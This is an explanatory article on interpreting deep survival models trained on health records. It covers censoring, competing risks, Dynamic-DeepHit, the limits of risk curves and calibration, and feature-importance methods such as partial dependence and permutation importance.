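# Interpreting deep survival models trained on electronic health records: feature importance, attention weights and their limits

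## How deep survival models read health records, and what an explanation could tell us

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death, a relapse or the failure of a transplanted organ. A deep survival model is a neural network that takes the data a hospital or registry holds on a patient and computes a probability distribution over the time of the event. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) cites a non-exhaustive online catalogue of more than 60 such models. A doctor cannot read the parameters of these networks like the coefficients of a regression, so developers often publish explanations alongside them: rankings of covariates (input variables such as age or creatinine), weights over past visits, and plots of predicted risk. What a reader can learn from such an explanation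 depends first on the network's inputs and outputs.

### Event times and censoring

Suppose a clinic follows three patients from diagnosis. Patient A dies in month 8, patient B moves away in month 14, alive at the last visit, and patient C dies in month 20. B's record is censored because follow-up ended before the event, so the clinic knows only that B survived longer than 14 months. B should still be included in the data. With all three patients, the estimated probability of surviving past month 8 is 2/3, since one of the three dies that month. Without B, the estimate falls to 1/2, because the data no longer include a patient known to have survived past month 8.

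Write $T$ for the event time and $x$ for everything the model receives about a patient. The survival function is the probability that the event has not occurred by time $t$:

$$S(t\mid x)=P(T>t\mid x).$$

The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at time $t$ among patients who have not yet had it. With $f$ for the probability density of $T$,

$$h(t\mid x)=\frac{f(t\mid x)}{S(t\mid x)},\qquad S(t\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\int_0^t h(u\mid x)\,du\Big),$$

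so either function determines the other. Many networks cut time into days or months instead. The hazard is then an ordinary probability, the chance of the event in this month given that the patient reached it, and the survival function is the product of one minus the hazard over all months so far. In the example the estimated hazard is 1/3 in month 8 and 1 in month 20, when C is the only patient still under observation.

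Often there is more than one way for follow-up to end in an event. A patient with lung disease may die of respiratory failure or of something else, and whichever comes first rules out the other. The quantity of interest is then the cumulative incidence function, the probability that an event of a given type has occurred by a given time. Ries and Seth (2025), in *TraCeR*, write $\lambda^k_l$ for the hazard of event type $k$ in interval $l$ and obtain

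$$F^k_j=\sum_{l=1}^{j}\lambda^k_l\,S_{l-1}.$$

Each term multiplies the chance of reaching interval $l$ without any event by the chance of event $k$ in that interval. Ignoring competing events can overstate risk. For example, if the monthly hazard is 10% for respiratory death and 10% for death from other causes, the cumulative incidence of respiratory death after 24 months is about 50%. Counting the other deaths as censoring, as if those patients could still die of respiratory failure later, gives 92%.

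Training usually maximises a likelihood. A patient who had the event contributes the predicted probability of an event at the observed time, and a censored patient contributes the predicted probability of surviving past the last contact. This works if the censoring time adds no information about the event time once the covariates are known. That is a strong assumption in intensive care. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu count discharge as censoring in *DySurv*, a model for intensive care records, but hospitals tend to discharge people who are getting better.

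The usual score for these models is the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs whose risks the model puts in the right order. Öğretir, Koskinen and colleagues (2024), in *SeqRisk*, define it as

$$C=\frac{\sum_{p,q}\mathbf{1}(t_p<t_q,\;e_p=1)\,\mathbf{1}(\hat R_p>\hat R_q)}{\sum_{p,q}\mathbf{1}(t_p<t_q,\;e_p=1)},$$

where $t_p$ is patient $p$'s observed time, $e_p=1$ means that the clinic saw the event, and $\hat R_p$ is the predicted risk. Suppose a model assigns risks of 0.6 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.2 to C. A and C form a comparable pair, and the order is right. A and B form another, since B was alive when A died, and there the order is wrong. B and C do not count, because nobody knows which of them lived longer. The C-index is 1/2, no better than chance.

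The C-index measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged. Nissen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ATLAS* that, with real data, nobody ever sees an individual's true survival curve. Each patient supplies only one outcome, so no score can compare a patient's predicted curve with the true one, and an explanation of the predicted curve's shape can't be checked against it either.

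### What a longitudinal record looks like

Textbook survival data has one row per patient, whereas a health record is a series of measurements taken at irregular times, with most values missing. Öğretir and colleagues used a public intensive care dataset that covers 37 clinical measurements over the first 48 hours of 11,976 stays, with more than 84% of the values missing. Their other hospital dataset contains twelve years of laboratory tests for 4,058 heart patients in Helsinki. After they grouped the tests by month and dropped the rarest, 98.34% of the possible values were missing. Even the most complete of the 685 tests was missing 23% of the time.

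Developers have to fill the empty cells, and their choice affects any later explanation of the model. Mesinovic and colleagues carry the last recorded value forward, arguing that clinicians would do the same. Where a series has no first value, they fill backward from the next one. If an explanation then ranks a patient's potassium at hour 2 as important, that value may come from a blood sample taken at hour 9. Other models take a missingness mask as an extra input, a row of zeros and ones that marks which covariates are missing at a visit. The mask itself can help prediction, since doctors order some tests only when they are worried.

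Patients keep producing data, and clinicians want the forecast to keep up. He (2023), in *Review for Dynamic Prediction in Clinical Survival Analysis*, defines dynamic prediction as estimating $P(T\ge u\mid T>t,\,Y(t))$, the chance of surviving to a horizon $u$ given survival to the prediction time $t$ and all measurements $Y(t)$ up to then, and renewing the estimate whenever a measurement arrives. Statisticians had two standard tools for this before neural networks. Landmarking picks a time, keeps the patients still at risk, and fits an ordinary survival model to their latest values. A joint model fits a smooth trajectory $m(t)$ to a biomarker and links it to the hazard:

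$$h(t)=h_0(t)\exp\{\gamma^{\top}w+\alpha\,m(t)\},$$

with $w$ for the patient's fixed covariates and $h_0$ for a baseline hazard. The coefficient $\alpha$ has a plain reading. If the biomarker's underlying level is one unit higher, the hazard is $e^{\alpha}$ times as high. That reading is only as good as the assumed trajectory and the assumed form of the hazard, and joint models become very hard to fit with dozens of biomarkers. Deep models drop those assumptions and take in far more covariates, but nothing in them corresponds to $\alpha$.

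### Dynamic-DeepHit step by step

Lee, Yoon and van der Schaar (2019) believed their model, *Dynamic-DeepHit*, was the first deep network for dynamic prediction with competing events. It is still a common baseline, and much of the argument about explanations concerns it. They trained it on UK Cystic Fibrosis Registry data from 5,883 adults, who had roughly yearly visits between 2009 and 2015, averaging 5.34 visits each. The data included 90 covariates, 79 of which vary over time. Of these patients, 491 died of respiratory failure, 114 died of other causes, and the remaining 89.72% were censored.

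An invented patient with two covariates illustrates the input format. FEV1% predicted measures lung function relative to that of a healthy person of similar age and build.

| Visit | FEV1% predicted | Weight (kg) | Mask (FEV1%, weight) | Months to next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 58 | 0, 0 | 11 |
| 2 | not measured | 57 | 1, 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 60 | 55 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network needs some number in the empty cell, and the mask marks that number as a filler.

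Visits 1 and 2 go into a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal vector, the hidden state $h_j$, from each step to the next. At visit $j$ it receives the values $x_j$, the mask $m_j$ and the time gap $\delta_j$, and it updates the hidden state by

$$h_j=(1-z_j)\odot h_{j-1}+z_j\odot\tilde h_j.$$

Here $\tilde h_j$ is a candidate state computed from the new inputs and the old state, $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and $z_j$, with entries between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the candidate replaces. The hidden state at visit 2 therefore summarises visits 1 and 2.

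An attention mechanism then averages these hidden states. A small network scores each earlier state against the last visit, $e_j=f_a(h_j,x_J,m_J)$, where $J$ is the number of visits. A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, converts the scores into attention weights $a_j$, and the result is the context vector

$$c=\sum_{j=1}^{J-1}a_j h_j.$$

If the invented patient's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, then the context vector is $c=0.3\,h_1+0.7\,h_2$. Visit 3, the last measurement, gets no attention weight because it goes directly into a separate subnetwork for each cause of death, together with the context vector. The newest values therefore affect the prediction both directly and through the attention scores.

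The last layer is one more softmax, this time over every combination of cause and month. Lee and colleagues count time from birth up to age 100 in monthly steps, which with two causes gives about 2,400 cells. Cell $o_{k,\tau}$ holds the predicted probability that the patient dies of cause $k$ in month $\tau$ of life. Some of that probability falls in months the patient has already survived, so the cumulative incidence at month $\tau^*$ needs rescaling:

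$$\hat F_k(\tau^*)=\frac{\sum_{t_J<\tau\le\tau^*}o_{k,\tau}}{1-\sum_{k'}\sum_{n\le t_J}o_{k',n}},$$

where $t_J$ is the time of the last visit. If the network puts 0.20 of its probability before the last visit and 0.04 on respiratory death in the five years after it, the predicted five-year risk is 0.04/0.80, or 5%. A covariate can raise that figure through the numerator, or through the denominator by shifting probability into the past.

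Training minimises the sum of three loss terms. The first is the negative log-likelihood of event times and causes, to which censored patients contribute their probability of surviving to the last contact. The second is a ranking loss. For each pair in which one patient died of cause $k$ a given time after the last visit and the other was still event-free after the same interval, it adds a penalty $\exp\{-(\hat F_k^{\text{died}}-\hat F_k^{\text{alive}})/\sigma\}$, which shrinks as the predicted risk of the patient who died rises relative to the other's. The third is a prediction loss, which penalises the recurrent network's errors in forecasting the covariates at the next visit, counting only those that were measured. This encourages the hidden states to carry information about how a patient's values will change, but the risk prediction may not use that information.

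The model's accuracy is good. For five-year predictions of respiratory death made at age 30, Lee and colleagues report a C-index of 0.942, compared with 0.931 for random survival forests with landmarking and 0.896 for a joint model. Their version of the index compares predicted risks at a set prediction time and horizon. The gap is wider for other causes of death, but there were 114 such deaths, so each 20% test set contains only about 23.

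DeepHit, the team's earlier network, uses only the last available measurements and scored 0.907, compared with 0.942 for Dynamic-DeepHit. The patient's trajectory probably matters, but this comparison can't isolate its effect because it removes both the recurrent network and the prediction loss. Any benefit from using the history may also come from information other than rates of change, such as past levels, the number of visits and the spacing between them.

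### Other model families

Cox-type networks such as DeepSurv keep the form of the classical Cox model, $h(t\mid x)=h_0(t)\exp\{g(x)\}$, but use a neural network to compute $g$. They therefore assume that the ratio of two patients' hazards is constant over time, an assumption that Mesinovic and colleagues say is often violated in practice.

Recurrent Deep Survival Machines build on *Deep Survival Machines* (2020), which represents the survival function as a mixture of standard parametric distributions and does not assume proportional hazards. At every time step, the recurrent version in the software package *auton-survival* (2022) uses the new covariates and the previous internal state to re-estimate the remaining time to the event.

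DySurv uses another kind of recurrent network to compress the series into a short latent vector. It is trained both to reconstruct the input from that vector and to predict the time of death, with time divided into ten equal periods.

Transformers use attention to relate all visits to one another directly. Ries and Seth apply attention over time within each covariate, then across covariates, and their model outputs a hazard for each event type. Öğretir and colleagues run a transformer over latent vectors to produce a Cox-type risk score. ATLAS uses small recurrent and transformer models to sample up to 10,000 possible futures for one patient, then computes a survival curve from them as if they were a cohort. Nissen and colleagues have tested it only on simulated patients.

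### Three questions behind one explanation

Two patients in intensive care each have a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL this morning. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear. In the first patient it has risen from 1.0 over two days, and in the second it has fallen from 4.0, so any doctor would see that the first patient's kidneys are failing and the second's are recovering. A model might predict a 30% risk of death within ten days for the first patient, alongside a chart that gives creatinine the longest bar. People could take that bar as an answer to at least three questions.

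An explanation could describe the model's computation by identifying which inputs it used for this prediction. The model may have used this morning's test result, the rise across results, or just the fact that somebody ordered the test three times in two days.

Another question about the model is how its prediction would change if a measurement were different. We can replace a creatinine value of 2.0 with 1.2, run the model again and compare the predictions, but we have to decide what else to alter. If yesterday's value was 1.5 and stays in place, the edited series describes a patient whose creatinine rose and then dropped. The edit has changed both the level and the direction, so we can't tell from the new prediction which of them mattered.

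A separate question is how a real change in the patient relates to the outcome. The weaker version is whether people whose creatinine rises die more often than similar people whose creatinine does not, and the stronger version is whether stopping the rise would save anyone. An analyst with the trained model and enough computing time can in principle determine what the model used and how it responds, but answering either version of the patient question also requires patient data. The stronger version further requires assumptions about why doctors treated the people they treated. Nissen and colleagues likewise say that using their own model to evaluate treatment policies would require an explicit causal framework, and that predictive accuracy alone could not justify that use.

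The answers can differ completely. Urea, another waste product, usually rises along with creatinine, so a network trained on both might happen to rely only on urea. Editing the creatinine value would then not change its prediction, even though rising creatinine would still be just as bad a sign in patients. Conversely, a network that relies on the mask responds strongly when an analyst flips a mask entry, although the patient's organs have not changed.

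The literature often blurs these questions. Lee and colleagues offer their covariate ranking to help clinicians interpret the model's predictions and "to understand the associations of covariates and survival over time". *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024), a review of explanation methods, describes learning which features "are influential for prediction or constitute risk factors". A feature's influence on a prediction is a property of the model, so it does not establish that the feature is a risk factor for the disease in a population. Where a model is accurate and its inputs are not entangled, the influential features may well be risk factors too, but researchers have to show this.

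In *TrajSurv*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither Dynamic-DeepHit nor Recurrent Deep Survival Machines fully explained how changes in clinical features over time relate to survival, though they acknowledge that Dynamic-DeepHit provided feature importance, attention weights and predicted risks. They argue that existing explanations mainly concern the absolute values of features at the times of measurement, while clinicians also act on rates of change, such as the change in creatinine used to define acute kidney injury. They use this argument to motivate their own model, which is driven by changes in a patient's measurements.

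The complaint is plausible, and it can mean two things. One is that a network like Dynamic-DeepHit responds to rising creatinine, since its input includes successive values and the time gaps between them, but the usual explanations don't show it. Better attribution methods or a more readable model could fix that. The other is that even a perfect account of the network's response to a rise wouldn't tell us what the rise means for the patient, whatever the architecture. We have to test case by case which of the two holds, and for which kind of explanation.

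## Reading predicted risk curves and choosing the output to explain

The easiest explanation to produce for a deep survival model is a plot of its predictions. To draw an updated risk curve for one patient, an analyst chooses a window, such as the next two years, and runs the model once per visit, using only the data recorded up to that visit. Each run gives one risk, which the analyst plots at the date of the visit. A chart below the curve usually shows a few covariates on the same time axis, so a doctor can see when the predicted risk changed and look for what happened to the patient around then.

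Lee and colleagues show displays of this kind for three cystic fibrosis patients, with lung function and days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital plotted alongside the predicted risks. In a patient who later died of respiratory failure, antibiotic days jumped at around age 23 and the predicted risk rose steeply. Lee and colleagues write that this patient's risk was higher than a censored patient's "presumably" because of the antibiotics and the falling lung function. They are right to hedge, because the figure shows only two of the network's 90 covariates. A patient who needs more antibiotics in hospital may also have lost weight or caught a new infection, and the curve would look the same whichever of these the network had used.

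A reader can easily pick the wrong cause for a rise in predicted risk. *DeepSOFA* (Shickel, Loftus and colleagues, 2019) trained a recurrent network to predict, hour by hour, whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. It plots the predictions for a 25-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis who died after 112 hours in intensive care. On the second day her chest pain worsened, she needed more oxygen, and her predicted risk began to rise. It later reached 50–80%, while a standard bedside score still gave about 5%. The curve would have been a useful warning, but chest pain isn't among the network's 14 inputs, which are variables such as blood pressure, urine output and ventilation. Her pain and predicted risk rose at the same time because both followed from her illness.

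### Why a curve can jump

Some movements of the curve need no new information about the patient's health. Suppose a model gives a patient event probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20 for years 1, 2 and 3. At entry, the two-year risk is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. If the patient is alive after year 1, the next two years are years 2 and 3, and the risk becomes

$$\frac{0.10+0.20}{1-0.10}=0.33.$$

The curve has risen by 13 percentage points without any new measurements because the window has moved into a more dangerous period. The three probabilities imply yearly hazards of 10%, 11% and 25%. The curve would have stayed flat if the hazard were constant and dropped if it were falling. If the analyst had instead plotted the risk of an event by the end of year 3, the same patient's curve would have fallen over that year, from 0.40 to 0.33.

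Now suppose that the patient comes to the clinic at the end of year 1, and that a blood test shows that creatinine has doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 mg/dL. The model's two-year risk is now 0.45. Two extra runs of the model can divide the rise, here with invented results:

| Information given to the model | Two-year risk | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Data at entry | 0.20 | |
| The same data, patient alive after year 1 | 0.33 | +0.13 |
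| A creatinine test at year 1, with the old value of 1.0 repeated | 0.38 | +0.05 |
| The same test with the real value of 2.0 | 0.45 | +0.07 |

The new creatinine value accounts for 7 points of the 25-point rise. More than half of the rise comes from the time survived, and another 5 points come from a test having been done. Someone who saw only the curve and the creatinine chart would probably attribute all 25 points to creatinine.

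That last share is the hardest to interpret. A repeated value of 1.0 also shows that creatinine has been stable for a year, which may lower the predicted risk and hide part of the effect of testing. In Dynamic-DeepHit, only the latest visit bypasses the recurrent network, so adding a visit sends the previous one through that network, and the prediction can shift even if every value is the same. The model's published formula also conditions on survival to the last measurement, so a new visit always changes the curve through both the time survived and the new data. To separate these effects, an analyst can rescale the old output to the new date, as in the second row of the table.

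The idea of repeating old values comes from *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019). To explain a rise between two times, the method builds a comparison series that keeps every test at its actual time but replaces each result after the earlier time with the last result before that time. If a patient's temperature was 99, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9°F at noon, 1, 2 and 3 pm, the comparison series for a rise since 1:30 pm is 99, 100.1, 100.1, 100.1. The method then uses the model's gradients to divide the difference between the predictions for the two series among the new results. Because both series contain the same tests at the same times, any effect of time or of testing cancels out. The method therefore explains only the part of the rise due to the new values, which may be much smaller than the rise shown on the screen.

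In one patient with presumed sepsis, the predicted risk of death rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. One explanation method picked out low urine output, a diastolic blood pressure of 55 mmHg, down from 72, and a mean blood pressure of 74 mmHg, down from 95. A simpler method, which looks for values that are common among patients who die, picked out a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen saturation of 100%. Before the rise, the patient's temperature was already 100.8°F, urine output was already low and saturation was already 100%, so these values better explain why the risk was high than why it rose.

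Across 40 alerts, an intensive care doctor and two medical students judged 57% of the results chosen by the gradient method to be signs of deterioration, compared with 24% of results chosen at random. This is evidence that the selections make clinical sense, but it doesn't show what triggered the alerts, because Hardt and colleagues generated those with a different network from the one they explained. More recent methods also explain the change in a prediction. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between consecutive predictions, and *Delta-XAI* adapts 14 existing explanation methods to the same task.

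The jaggedness of a risk curve depends partly on how the model was trained. Hardt and colleagues added a penalty on the squared change between successive predictions, $\eta\sum_t(p_t-p_{t-1})^2$. With $\eta=0.005$, their example patient's curve was much less noisy and kept its shape, but its absolute level was lower. A small wiggle in an unsmoothed curve may therefore need no clinical explanation.

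### Choosing the output

Importance scores and attributions explain a number, and a survival model offers several. Nguyen and Guilloux (2026), in *DynSurvX*, a method for attributing dynamic survival predictions, write $\pi(t\mid t_P)$ for the probability of surviving to $t$, as predicted at time $t_P$. An analyst can explain this probability at one horizon $t_H$, or the restricted mean survival time, which is the expected time alive between $t_P$ and $t_H$:

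$$\int_{t_P}^{t_H}\pi(t\mid t_P)\,dt.$$

Other options are the median survival time, the log-risk score $g(x)$ of a Cox-type network, and the whole curve.

A covariate can strongly affect survival yet show no effect in some of these numbers. Major surgery, for example, may raise the risk of death at first and lower it later. The first column of figures below continues the earlier example, and the second describes an otherwise identical patient who has the covariate. Deaths are spread evenly within each year.

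| | Without the covariate | With the covariate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of death in years 1, 2, 3 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.16, 0.04, 0.08 |
| Survival at one year | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Survival at two years | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Survival at three years | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Restricted mean over three years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Median survival | undefined | undefined |

The covariate looks harmful at one year, irrelevant at two and protective at three. Its effect on the restricted mean is zero, so an attribution method that compares these two patients on that output assigns it zero. Which patient ranks as riskier also depends on the output. Halfway through year 2, the patient with the covariate has the higher cumulative risk, 18% against 15%, but the lower current hazard. *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk* (2022) shows that this kind of disagreement also affects training, because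 a loss based on cumulative risk can penalise a model for ranking patients correctly by their current hazard.

The log-risk score has a different limitation. A network such as DeepSurv assumes that hazard ratios are constant over time, so it can't represent a covariate that is harmful early and protective late. The model can only show one direction of effect, or none, so an explanation of the score will miss the reversal even if it occurs in patients.

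For a model that fits the data, explaining the log-hazard can avoid interactions that arise only from the choice of output. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* that a Cox model with independent covariates and no interactions on the log-hazard scale shows interactions when an analyst decomposes its hazard or its survival function. Suppose that two risk factors each double the hazard. Each adds 0.69 to the log-hazard, with or without the other. At a time when 90% of patients with neither factor are alive, one factor lowers survival from 90% to 81%, a loss of 9 points, and adding the other lowers it from 81% to 66%, a loss of 15. Later, when survival without either factor is 30%, the first factor lowers survival by 21 points and the second by only 8, because survival with one factor is already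 down to 9%. A reader could mistake this for a biological interaction that changes over time, although the model contains no such interaction.

The median is the time at which the survival curve falls to one half, $\inf\{t-t_P:\pi(t\mid t_P)\le 0.5\}$. The formula printed in *DynSurvX* has the inequality reversed, which would give zero for every patient. If the curve is still above one half at the last time the model covers, there is no median. This is normal in hospital data. For example, 1,743 of the 20,258 admissions in the intensive care dataset that Zeng and colleagues took from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, ended in death. Software that replaces a missing median with the end of the time range gives many patients the same value, and covariates that distinguish those patients will then appear to have no effect.

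Nguyen and Guilloux compared explanations of the restricted mean and the median on simulated data, data from 312 patients with liver disease, and a breast cancer cohort. The two gave broadly similar patterns "when the median is well-defined". That is reassuring when choosing between them, but both reduce the curve to one length of time, so their agreement doesn't rule out the kind of cancellation in the table. It is safer to explain survival at an early and a late horizon, or to attribute the whole curve time point by time point as *SurvSHAP(t)* (2022) does, before summarizing it as one number. An explanation should also state its output, prediction time and horizon, since "creatinine raised the risk" may be true at one year and false at three.

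### When the curve has the wrong height

A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 40% will expect about 40 in 100 such patients to have the event. A model with this property is calibrated. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (2026) defines it for survival at time $t$ as

$$P\big(T>t\mid \hat S(t\mid X)=p\big)=p$$

for every predicted probability $p$.

A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose 50 patients have a true risk of 4% and another 50 have a true risk of 16%. One model predicts exactly these risks and another predicts 12% and 48%. Both rank the patients in the same order and have the same C-index, but the second overstates every patient's risk threefold and would frighten the half given a risk of 48%. Miscalibration also distorts explanations. If one covariate separates the groups, an attribution on the probability scale will assign it a difference of 36 percentage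 points instead of 12.

The Brier score can detect the problem. With complete follow-up, it is the average squared gap between predicted survival and what happened:

$$\mathrm{BS}(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\mathbf 1(T_i>t)-\hat S(t\mid x_i)\big)^2.$$

Lower is better, and with censored patients the average needs weights. In the example the calibrated model can expect a score of 0.086 and the inflated one 0.141. Zeng and colleagues report both measures for several models on MIMIC-III and on eICU, an intensive care database from many American hospitals. Three of the models they used for comparison are enough to show the pattern:

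| Model | MIMIC-III C-index | MIMIC-III Brier | eICU C-index | eICU Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic-DeepHit | 0.768 | 0.072 | 0.818 | 0.051 |
| Random survival forest | 0.784 | 0.053 | 0.804 | 0.042 |
| Gradient-boosted Cox model | 0.766 | 0.054 | 0.781 | 0.043 |

The Brier score reflects both how well a model ranks patients and how well it is calibrated. On MIMIC-III, Dynamic-DeepHit has a much worse Brier score than the random survival forest, but the forest also ranks patients better. The boosted Cox model ranks patients about as well as Dynamic-DeepHit and has a better Brier score (0.054 against 0.072). On eICU, Dynamic-DeepHit ranks patients better than the forest but still has a worse Brier score. Poor calibration probably explains Dynamic-DeepHit's worse scores in these last two comparisons.

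*Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024) traces the same weakness in the original DeepHit to its design. The network must distribute all of its probability over a fixed range of times, as if everybody had the event by the end, so the predicted risks are too high if most patients never have it. Dynamic-DeepHit shares this assumption, which is reasonable for death before age 100 in the cystic fibrosis data, where Lee and colleagues found Brier scores comparable to those of the best competing models. It fits death in hospital poorly, since most patients go home. It can also bend an updated risk curve upward. As the end of the range approaches, the remaining probability is spread over fewer months, so the conditional risk climbs towards 100% unless new measurements counteract it.

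The ranking loss may also contribute to poor calibration, because it rewards the network for pushing patients' risks further apart even when their order is already right. The evidence is mixed. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (2026) found that a network trained only to rank was about as well calibrated as likelihood-based models once a baseline curve was fitted to its scores. On four pathology datasets, the ranking network's mean Brier score was 0.144, against 0.140 for a Cox loss. A mixture of ranking and likelihood losses did worst, at 0.193. Dynamic-DeepHit also mixes the two, though with different loss functions.

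Lee and colleagues argue that discrimination should come first and calibration second, because there are more candidates for lung transplants than donor lungs and doctors have to decide who goes first. A curve that overstates risk may do little harm to that decision, but it does more harm when a doctor reads it as an individual prognosis. DeepSOFA discriminates well between patients who die and patients who survive, yet Shickel and colleagues found that it gave survivors an average risk of 20–40% and non-survivors 60–90%. Only about one hospital admission in ten ended in death. Even the lowest of these figures imply an average prediction of about 24%, more than twice that rate, although patients who stay longer do die more often. The woman with cystic fibrosis died, which makes her curve look accurate, but many survivors also had alarming curves.

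Developers can correct the height of the curves after training. *Isotonic Survival Regression* does this for deep Cox models by learning a non-decreasing map from predicted to corrected probabilities, so no two patients swap ranks at a given time. The analyst has to check the calibration of an updated curve again at each prediction time, among the patients still at risk, because good calibration at admission doesn't guarantee it a year later. The correction also changes the size of every jump, so attributions computed on the old output no longer add up to the displayed risk and the analyst has to recompute them.

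## Ranking covariates by how far they move the predicted risk

A risk curve describes one patient. To find out which covariates matter to a model across a whole cohort, analysts usually alter one covariate for every patient and measure how much the predictions or their accuracy change. Lee and colleagues ranked the covariates in their cystic fibrosis data by how much the predictions changed.

### Partial dependence in Dynamic-DeepHit

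Their method is partial dependence, an older statistical tool that Lee and colleagues extended to longitudinal data. Write $X_d$ for the covariate of interest and $X_{\setminus d}$ for the rest of the patient's record. For event type $k$ and a horizon $\Delta t$ after the last visit $t_J$, the partial dependence at the value $x$ is

$$\gamma_k(\Delta t,x)=\mathbb E\big[\hat F_k(t_J+\Delta t\mid X_d=x,\,X_{\setminus d})\big]\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat F_k\big(t^i_{J}+\Delta t\mid X_d=x,\,X^i_{\setminus d}\big).$$

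For example, the analyst sets every patient's FEV1% predicted to 40, leaves the rest of each record unchanged, and runs the network to predict each patient's probability of respiratory death within five years. The average of these predictions is one point on a curve, and repeating the procedure with other values of FEV1% gives the rest.

Lee and colleagues ranked the covariates separately for each cause of death, using only each covariate's smallest and largest values in the data. They calculated the average predicted five-year risk at both values and sorted the covariates by the absolute difference. Their printed formula subtracts the risk at the maximum from the risk at the minimum, but their table uses the opposite sign, so a plus in the table means that higher values raise the predicted risk.

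The formula doesn't specify whether the new value replaces the covariate at every visit or only at the latest, or how to handle the missingness mask, so anyone repeating this has to decide both. If a patient's FEV1% was missing at a visit and the analyst writes in 40 without changing the mask, the network receives the 40 still marked as missing.

### What the cystic fibrosis ranking contains

Of the 90 covariates, these seven moved the predicted risk of respiratory death most. The last row adds an infection that ranked tenth:

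| Covariate, from minimum to maximum | Respiratory death (percentage points) | Death from other causes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| FEV1% predicted | −3.3 | −1.2 |
| Days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital | +3.2 | +1.4 |
| Gram-negative infection | −2.9 | −1.3 |
| FEV1 (volume of air, unadjusted) | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Weight | −2.6 | −1.1 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Colonic stricture | −2.4 | −0.6 |
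| *Burkholderia cepacia* infection | +1.6 | not in top 15 |

About 8% of the patients died of respiratory failure during the study and 2% died of other causes. Most clinical research on cystic fibrosis had concentrated on lung function, and Lee and colleagues take the ranking as confirmation that the history of intravenous antibiotics and nutritional status also matter. Earlier clinical studies had linked both to survival. The network therefore seems to have learned sensible associations, although antibiotic days may matter mainly as a sign of how ill a patient already is.

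Other entries are harder to believe. According to the table, a Gram-negative infection lowers the predicted risk of respiratory death by almost as much as good lung function does, even though *B. cepacia*, a Gram-negative bacterium, raises it. A colonic stricture, a narrowing of the bowel, also appears protective. Both conditions lower the predicted risk of both causes of death, so neither is lowering the risk of one cause simply by raising the risk of the other. Perhaps few patients had these conditions, or the registry recorded them in an unexpected way. Lee and colleagues discuss *B. cepacia* but not the other two conditions.

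The exact order deserves little weight because the table has no error bars and few patients died of other causes. Lee and colleagues write that antibiotic days influenced the risk of those deaths more than FEV1% did, but the two differ by 0.2 percentage points, and retraining the network from a different random start might well reverse their order.

Comparing only the two extremes also distorts the ranking. Suppose each day of antibiotics adds 0.02 percentage points of risk, and nearly all patients had between 0 and 30 days, but one had 200. The score is then 4 points, although the difference across nearly all patients is only 0.6. In their review, Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues recommend using quantiles or randomly sampled values, which avoid unrealistic settings when a covariate has outliers. Comparing the extremes can also make the score too low when the response is U-shaped. Potassium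 is dangerous when it is too low or too high, so a model might predict a risk of 12% at both extremes and 4% in between. The two-point score would be zero, but a plot of the whole curve would show the dip.

### Permutation importance for series

Partial dependence does not use the patients' outcomes, so a covariate can rank high even if the model's response to it is wrong. Permutation importance takes outcomes into account by measuring how much accuracy the model loses when one covariate's values are shuffled among the patients. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence Models for Time-to-Event Outcome* found that this method and Shapley attributions were the main ways of explaining such models in cardiovascular research. *Forecasting Waitlist Trajectories for Patients With Metabolic Dysfunction–Associated Steatohepatitis Cirrhosis* applied permutation importance to DeepHit in patients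 waiting for a liver transplant, shuffling each covariate 20 times and recording the average change in the C-index.

The resulting score doesn't show whether a covariate raises or lowers the predicted risk, and it depends on which patients are in the sample. In *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models*, a study of people with type 2 diabetes, a history of cardiovascular disease was the most important predictor among all patients. Age ranked first among patients without such a history, since they all had the same value for that predictor.

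Repeated measurements complicate the shuffling. An analyst could treat each measurement at each visit as a separate covariate, but a person's blood pressure at one visit is usually close to that at the visits before and after. Shuffling a single visit then costs the model little, and every visit may look unimportant. Sood and Craven (2022), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, therefore swap whole stretches of a series between patients. Their method is called Temporal Importance Model Explanation, or TIME. For covariate $j$ and the window from time step $k_1$ to $k_2$, the importance is

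$$I(j,[k_1,k_2])=\frac1{|P|}\sum_{\pi\in P}\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\Big\{L\big[y_i,f(X_i^{\pi})\big]-L\big[y_i,f(X_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on patient $i$ with outcome $y_i$, $M$ is the number of patients and $P$ is a set of random shuffles. $X_i^{\pi}$ is patient $i$'s record with that one window replaced by the same window from the patient whom shuffle $\pi$ assigns to $i$.

TIME first swaps the entire series. If the loss rises by more than chance would explain, it finds the longest stretch at the start of the series, and then the longest at the end, that it can swap with almost no increase in loss. The period between them is the important window. Finally, it shuffles the values inside that window within each patient to test whether their order matters.

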